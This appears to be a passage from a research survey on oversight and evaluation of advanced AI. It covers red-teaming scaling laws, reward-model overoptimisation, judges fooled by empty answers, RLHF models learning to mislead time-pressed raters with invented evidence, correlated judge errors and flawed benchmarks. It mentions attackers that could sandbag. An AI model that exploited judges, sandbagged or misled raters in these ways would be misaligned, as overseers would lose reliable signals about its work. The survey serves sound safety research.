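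Those figures are based only on the final answer. When Wu and colleagues also counted unsafe material in the reasoning as a failure, more reasoning made models less robust, because each extra token is another chance for something unsafe to appear. One model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to under 20% on this measure. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal, since a secret has leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, while a planted instruction may appear there without affecting what the model does. Hiding the reasoning helps, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct it. A model that uses tools while reasoning may also act before it reaches a final answer.

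The other reply, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), finds that reasoning adds to the robustness a model already has. Longer reasoning gave one image-and-text model little protection at first, but helped significantly after researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. Reasoning cannot stop an attack if the model has already misread the input. This may also be why search helped KataGo so little, because the search relied on a network that misjudged the ring.

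### The gap between attacker and target

A target's robustness also depends on the attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 combinations of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first retrained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would not refuse. The attackers then used four methods that resemble human persuasion to elicit 50 harmful behaviours, with up to 25 attempts at each. Their attack success rate is the share of behaviours that an attacker elicited at least once.

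Ability was a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Better models were better attackers, and they were also harder to attack. To combine the two effects, the researchers converted each score p to logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and fitted a line for each target. The typical line was:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 · [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

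An attacker that matches its target succeeds on about 31% of behaviours, according to this formula. For their forecast, Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. The formula then gives a human success rate of 11% against a target that scores 95%, and 0.7% against one that scores 99%.

Suppose a human red team tries to elicit 50 harmful behaviours from the model that scores 99%. If the attempts are independent, the team has about a 71% chance of eliciting none. Yet an attacker as capable as that model would elicit about 16 on average. The red team's clean result would be reassuring about human attackers, but it would provide little evidence about attacks by other AI systems.

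Developers would therefore need capable models as attackers. But an attacker as capable as the target is just as hard to supervise, and it could sandbag by reporting that it found nothing. People could also use each new open model to attack systems already in use, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting those systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. They found that a model's success as an attacker correlated most strongly with its scores in social sciences such as psychology, and they suggest that developers measure persuasion as well as technical knowledge. The correlation does not show that social science knowledge makes a model a better attacker, since better models do better on almost every subject.

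The curve is less dependable for superhuman targets than its formula suggests. No model can score above 100% on a test, so MMLU-Pro cannot measure how far a model is beyond human level. Better attacks also shift the curve in the attacker's favour. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, although the Llama 2 models also refused many harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Developers' safety choices can evidently matter as much as a model's ability.

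Panfilov and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* as agreeing that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, but its correlations show the opposite. The choice of models may explain some of the difference. *Safetywashing* included Llama 2, which combines modest ability with strong resistance, whereas Panfilov and colleagues excluded the four unusual Llama models from their trend for targets. The attacks also differed, since *Safetywashing* took its attacks from an existing collection, while Panfilov and colleagues used attackers that responded to each target.

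The Go adversary is a more serious exception. It is far weaker than KataGo by any general measure of Go ability, so a curve of this kind would predict that it almost always loses. It wins because it trained specifically against KataGo. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not cover specialised attackers, though they note that language models trained to attack one target have often done poorly against newer ones. A developer could address this by training a new attacker for each model. Human red-teamers may then be able to find faults in a superhuman system by training a program to search for them and learning from what it finds, as the Go expert did.

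### From Go to general systems

The Go result refutes the general claim that a system far above human level must be robust. KataGo's developer and many others in the computer Go community have confirmed the ring attack. Go should also have been a favourable case for robustness. An attacker has few legal moves to choose from, the program trains against an opponent from the beginning, and playing well does not conflict with being hard to exploit. A chatbot, by contrast, has to handle almost any text while remaining helpful.

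In other respects KataGo is a poor guide to general systems. It only plays Go and learned only from playing itself, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Developers can't warn KataGo about rings in words, but they can put a warning in a language model's instructions, and the experiments on reasoning suggest that models with more time to reason follow clear instructions better. KataGo's mistakes also lose games without revealing anything about its aims, so they provide no evidence on whether a capable system would deliberately misbehave.

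The attack also relied on extensive access to the Go program. The adversary could play against a fixed copy as often as the researchers liked and consult that copy's network at every turn. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot has a limited number of attempts, and the company may notice them and respond. A model in training has access more like the Go adversary's, since it can try millions of answers against a fixed reward model.

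## How reward models, AI judges and human raters fail under optimisation

When a developer trains a language model against a fixed reward model, the reward model's predicted ratings usually keep rising, but the answers improve for a while and then get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI judges and human raters can fail in similar ways.

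### A gold scorer and its proxies

To measure the decline, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and paying people to rate them all would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" scorer, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. The experiment had three steps:

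1. The gold scorer marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold scorer.

One way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers to a request and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows:

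R(d) = d(a − b·d)

R is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. As an illustration, suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The last column of the table assumes that the proxy's score rises in line with d, which is roughly what happened at high levels of optimisation.

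| Answers per request (n) | d | True quality | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

A developer without a gold scorer sees only the proxy score, shown in the last column. As the number of answers to choose from grows from 150 to 22,000, the chosen answer's proxy score rises by half while its true quality falls by a quarter. With 24 million answers, the one with the highest proxy score is no better than an answer picked at random.

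Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, d(a − b·ln d). In both cases b fell steadily as the proxy reward model got larger, so larger reward models were harder to exploit.

The size of the model being trained made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true quality at about the same d as one with 1.2 billion, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, but only two sizes were compared. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

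### Stopping early, more labels and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising when true quality is near its peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty in the RLHF objective acted like early stopping and did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. Developers could also collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times would raise true quality by b·d·ln k, but they did not test this.

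More ratings also move the peak further out, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Under the rule, K should grow with the logarithm of M. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would roughly double the useful K and raise the achievable gain by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues derived the rule for an idealised case in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. They then tested it with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. On tasks that few people can judge, a developer may struggle to collect even 10,000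 comparisons.

An ensemble of reward models can reduce overoptimisation without additional ratings. The developer trains several models that differ only by chance, and distrusts answers on which they disagree. The developer can either use the lowest score that any model gives or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), both methods eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per request. Using the average without a penalty did not eliminate it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

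Running several reward models takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single reward model with three separate output layers did about as well as three full models.

Some training methods avoid a separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

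Ensembles work because their members make different mistakes. If the raters consistently prefer a certain kind of flawed answer, every member will learn the same preference and there will be no disagreement to detect. Gao and colleagues' experiment could not show this failure because it treated the gold scorer as always right.

### AI judges that accept empty answers

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can use a language model as a judge. For problems with a known solution, the judge reads the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. A collapsed training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) to discover a serious weakness in this method, which they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model they were training had stopped solving problems and was instead writing short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:",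 which the judge marked as correct.

They then tried ten such responses on 12 judges, using five sets of questions. Some of the responses were opening phrases in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often selected judges accepted these responses as correct, next to the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary grading. "Worst" is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set of questions.

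| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary grading | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

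A judge's accuracy on normal answers is a poor guide to how often it accepts empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 4 Sonnet grade normal answers about equally well, but Qwen accepts empty ones more than five times as often. Claude still accepted a blank space as the solution to 57.7% of one set of mathematics problems.

The last two rows show the effect of adding training examples that target this failure. Other researchers had made Multi-sub RM by training Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 grading examples. To make Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled "incorrect". This cut the average rate from 1.1% to 0.1% and the worst from 11.5% to 2.9%, while agreement with human graders stayed almost the same. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen model had come from the ordinary training in grading.

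Simpler fixes were unreliable. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote over five tries, raised the average rate at which it was fooled on school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%. Leaving out the question, so that the judge only compared two answers, cut the larger Qwen model's rate on the same problems from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

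Zhao and colleagues kept the ten test responses out of the new training data, so their judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But ten fixed responses are a much weaker test than an adaptive attack.

Judges' errors can also distort tests of robustness. Some attacks sample many answers and keep the one a judge rates most harmful. As *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out, this selects for harmless answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones, so the measured attack success rate can go up without the attack getting better.

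### Which flaw a model finds first

A judge may have many flaws that no model exploits during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue that exploitation depends on a flaw's exposure, which is how often the model happens to produce the flawed answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If 2% of a model's answers are a lone bracket and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 answers will reward the bracket about three times. A phrase that makes up 1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time will be rewarded about 2.3 times. The model should therefore learn the bracket first, even though the judge is more likely to accept the phrase.

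Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against seven judges in 36 runs, and the model exploited the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but that flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The judge's ordinary accuracy was again a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate was exploited in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate in one.

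The model never exploited a judge on easy problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one of the eight to earn a reward, so training gives it about 2.6 times as much weight as it would on an easy problem. If this holds for larger models, flaws in a judge will matter most on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, the same tasks developers would use to push it beyond human level.

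Developers can use the exposure score to find the most urgent flaw before training starts, but other flaws remain after they repair it. Lyu and colleagues imitated a repair by using a rule to block one flawed answer. In three of four runs, they had correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit instead.

Lyu and colleagues made exploitation more likely than it would normally be in these experiments by adding flawed answers to the model's earlier training. They had to do this because only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 flaws under study. In control runs without the added answers, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 training steps. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run shows that exploitation can happen without adding flawed answers, but neither study measures how often.

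### Human raters under time pressure

People are less likely than an AI judge to accept a blank space as a solution. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF could still teach a model to fool them. They had two tasks with known answers:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
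- In the programming task, a model wrote a short program. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew the programming language well. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, a specialised one based on careful judgements of similar arguments and a general one based on votes from a public chatbot website.

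| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rates for wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they reflect how convincing its mistakes were. Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after RLHF, although the model was barely more accurate. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after RLHF.

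After RLHF, the model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with more plausible quotations and statistics, some of them invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own test cases, which the programs often passed. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

The programming result depends partly on a reward that Wen and colleagues designed. In a pilot study, raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This crude reward agreed with raters' judgements almost as well as raters agreed with each other. Training on true correctness instead improved the model's accuracy and made it mislead raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

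Three minutes is short, since most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read the whole passage. With unlimited time, people can answer these questions, as earlier readers did to establish the correct answers. The time limit is a way to imitate the position of someone overseeing a superhuman model, who may be unable to find the mistake however long they have, on tasks where researchers can still check the result.

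Wen and colleagues tried using a probe to detect faulty programs automatically. The probe had been almost perfect on programs from a model with a planted backdoor, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, whose misleading behaviour nobody had planted.

They recommend that other models help raters by writing critiques, generating tests or breaking a task into parts, but they did not measure whether this reduces false approvals. They also note that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Critiques may well help a rater who lacks only time. The benefit is less certain when the rater can check neither the answer nor the critique, because the critic may have missed the same mistake as the model.

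### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Measuring how often two models make the same mistakes requires some care, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as:

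(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges, but controlling for the graded model's accuracy still left a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the two models actually scored 41% and 51%. Excluding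 a model from judging its own answers therefore doesn't remove this bias, because judges also favour models similar to themselves.

The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. These results are correlations, and nobody has yet tested whether the bias disappears when a model is made less similar to its judge but kept equally capable.

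Using a panel of judges is an obvious remedy, but shared errors make it weaker than it looks. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much statistically as those of this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. A model trained on the panel's judgements could be rewarded by all nine judges for a wrong answer to any of those items.

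Recent models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another when used as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

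Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The small models made different mistakes from the frontier models, but also many more of them. The accuracy of the panel's majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three frontier judges alone. On a separate set of safety questions, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%, the best result of any panel.

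Changing the type of judge does not guarantee different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make grading decisions, and found that the two kinds made largely the same errors. Both may apply the grading instructions too literally, in which case a developer could fix the problem by rewriting the instructions. If the errors come from similar training data, the developer would need a judge with a different source of information, such as the result of running a program or an experiment.

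## Measuring abilities that no human can grade

A capability test needs questions that are hard for the model, correct answers, and a reliable way to compare the model's answers with the correct ones. All three become harder to provide as models improve. Models solve the hardest questions, surpass the expertise of the people who wrote the answer key, and eventually attempt tasks for which nobody can write a key.

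### Tests that run out of hard questions

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Professional mathematicians wrote its hardest part, Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that these problems can take experts weeks. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On a corrected version of the test, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% by June 2026, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for its September model.

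The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test cannot rank the top models, because a model that solves all 41 problems easily gets the same score as one that barely solves them. It also gives little evidence of reliability, since by the 3/n rule a model with a perfect score on 41 problems could still fail about 7% of similar ones.

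METR, another research organisation, has reached a similar limit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours".

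A full score can also overstate ability if the model has seen the material before. Astra scored 100% on a security benchmark called ExploitBench but, as noze notes, only 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. FrontierMath raises the same concern because OpenAI paid for it and can see many of the problems. The results that Epoch AI published for GPT-5.4 Pro are inconclusive. The model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had held back. On the easier Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems where OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of those where it did not. Neither difference was statistically significant.

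Test writers can respond to saturation with harder questions for as long as they can still answer the questions themselves.

### Answer keys that are worse than the model

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, was 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected or removed 19 of 50. If each of those 19 faults would have made the grader reject a correct answer, a flawless mathematician could have scored at most 62% on the original Tier 4.

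Scores rose across the board after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied. So part of the jump from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to Fable 5's 88% comes from the corrected answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a smaller case from January 2026. After Epoch repaired the grader for one problem, it rechecked the stored answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

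SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to grade solutions to 500 programming tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faulty tasks outside the audit. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

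Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 10% of questions, a model is wrong on 5%, and the errors are independent. The model and the key will disagree on about 14.5% of questions. The model will be right in about two thirds of those cases, so a developer who treats every disagreement as the model's mistake will be wrong about most of them.

Disagreements also show reviewers where to look for errors. But this kind of search can miss an error that the key's author and the reviewing model both make. People still have to confirm each flag, which they could do for FrontierMath because expert mathematicians can still follow the solutions.

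### Grading without a key

When nobody can write an answer key, a developer can ask another model to judge each answer. The judges in the previous section failed partly because a model had learned to exploit them. In a test, a judge's ordinary mistakes are enough to distort the result, even if the model being tested hasn't learned to exploit the judge.

Take a judge that is right 90% of the time, whether the answer in front of it is correct or not. If a model's true accuracy is b, the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones:

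measured score = 0.9 · b + 0.1 · (1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8 · b

A model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 89.2%. The better model makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the judge scores it only 3.2 points higher. A tester would need about six times as many questions to tell the two apart as they would with a perfect answer key. No model can score above 90% unless the judge makes some of the same mistakes.

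If the tester knows how often the judge errs, they can use the formula in reverse to calculate the true score from the measured one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects its estimate in this way, using the judge's rates of true and false acceptance. Near the top of the scale, however, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed accuracy. Suppose the measured score is 89.2% and the tester assumes the judge is right 90% of the time, which gives a true accuracy of 99%. If the judge is actually right 91% of the time, the true accuracy is 97.8%, so the model makes more than twice as many mistakes as the tester believed. If the judge is right only 89% of the time, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of just over 100%.

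Correlated errors can do more harm than blurring the difference between models. The last column below assumes that the questions are yes-or-no and that the model is right whenever the judge is, so the judge shares all of the model's mistakes.

| Model's true accuracy | Measured score, independent errors | Measured score, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 100% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 91% |
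| 100% | 90% | 90% |

When the models and the judge share errors, better models rank lower, because each mistake a better model corrects becomes a new disagreement with the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens under these assumptions.

In a test closer to real use, Llama-3-70B, which answers 79% of the questions on a standard knowledge test correctly, supplied the answer key for grading the ten best models on that test. Its labels badly distorted the true ranking but did not reverse it. Leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, so to guarantee the right order, a judge might have to be right more than 99% of the time for every model it grades. That requirement covers the worst case, and a less accurate judge may get the order right by luck.

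### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers can correct a judge's bias by having people grade a small random sample of the same answers:

estimated score = judge's average on many answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two methods from this family on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to the right answer than using a small number of expert labels alone.

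The saving has a limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. With an unlimited supply of judgements, each human label is worth at most this many:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's grades are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed. A precise result that would take 10,000 labels without the judge still takes at least 5,000 with it.

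The saving may be much smaller. In the example with independent errors, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's grades are as useful as about 1,340 human labels alone when the judge grades the 95% model, and about 1,070 when it grades the 99% model. In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, the judge less than doubled the effective number of human labels, except when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one.

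The proof covers unbiased estimates from randomly chosen samples, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels needed by up to three quarters, which makes tasks with easily checked answers valuable. But the correction relies on human grades being correct, so a developer cannot use it where people cannot grade even a sample.

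### Unsolved problems and machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a simple program can check answers to some questions that nobody can answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collects 68 problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The check requires no mathematical insight, so the test works even if the model is far better at mathematics than anyone who runs it.

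Checking proofs by hand is much harder. Scientific American describes a two-day meeting at Harvard where paid experts graded AI-written proofs, though reviewing a proof usually takes half a year or more. The experts accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some answers were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems (3%). This test will not saturate soon, but for now it reveals little about weaker models, because a model that almost solved 20 problems would score zero, the same as one that understood none of them. Nobody knows how hard the individual problems are, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes the choice of problems as highly subjective.

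A formal proof establishes only the statement as written. If the Lean version of a conjecture differs slightly from the one mathematicians care about, a model can pass by proving the wrong statement. The same problem limits the method outside mathematics. A model could in principle prove that the million lines of code in OpenAI's example meet a specification, and a computer could check the proof. But people would still have to write a specification that captures everything they mean by "safe", and for advice on strategy or policy, a formal specification may not be possible.

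### Checking a model's answers against each other

Even without an answer key, people can sometimes see that two answers cannot both be right. A forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test. The tester looks for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between the true answers. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

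"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Some changes to a position should not affect its rating, such as rotating the board when there are no pawns and no castling, or playing the only legal move.

| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
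|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Severe contradictions were rare but easy to recognise. In one position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to zero after Black played the recommended move. Giving the program eight times as much search still left between about a seventh and a third of the failures. Deliberately searching for bad positions found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling. As with the Go adversary, people could expose the program's mistakes without playing better than it did.

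Language models did far worse at forecasting. GPT-4 strongly contradicted itself on 10.9% of pairs in which one question was the negation of the other, and on 16.0% of sets where a quantity, such as a sporting record, could only move in one direction. The figure was 58.8% for questions involving conditional probabilities. These models are old, and GPT-4 was already more consistent than GPT-3.5. But it improved much less on conditional probabilities, so harder checks may remain useful for longer.

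Fluri and colleagues also tested whether fixing one kind of inconsistency would fix the rest. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trained a model to pass a known list of checks could easily mistake passing them for general consistency.

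Passing a consistency check is weak evidence of ability, even when nobody has trained the model to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question about probability can satisfy the checks on negation, paraphrase and conditional probability without knowing anything about the subject. Consistency checks can prove that a superhuman model is wrong somewhere, but they cannot measure how often it is right.

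### Weak supervisors for strong models

Another approach is to build a better grader out of the strong model itself. A model that can write complicated code may already be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. If so, people need only bring out this knowledge, and their own imperfect labels might be enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team tested the idea with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed three steps:

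1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best result it could reach.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and that ceiling the student had closed:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

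If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered only about 25%. Rewarding the student during training for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. This helps only if the student's predictions are more accurate than the supervisor's labels.

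On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors and over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. Training a chain of intermediate models, each labelling examples for the next, improved the results.

Results were poorest on the task closest to alignment work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The chain of intermediate models did not help. A reward model trained on weak labels would therefore stay close to its supervisor's level, at least with these methods.

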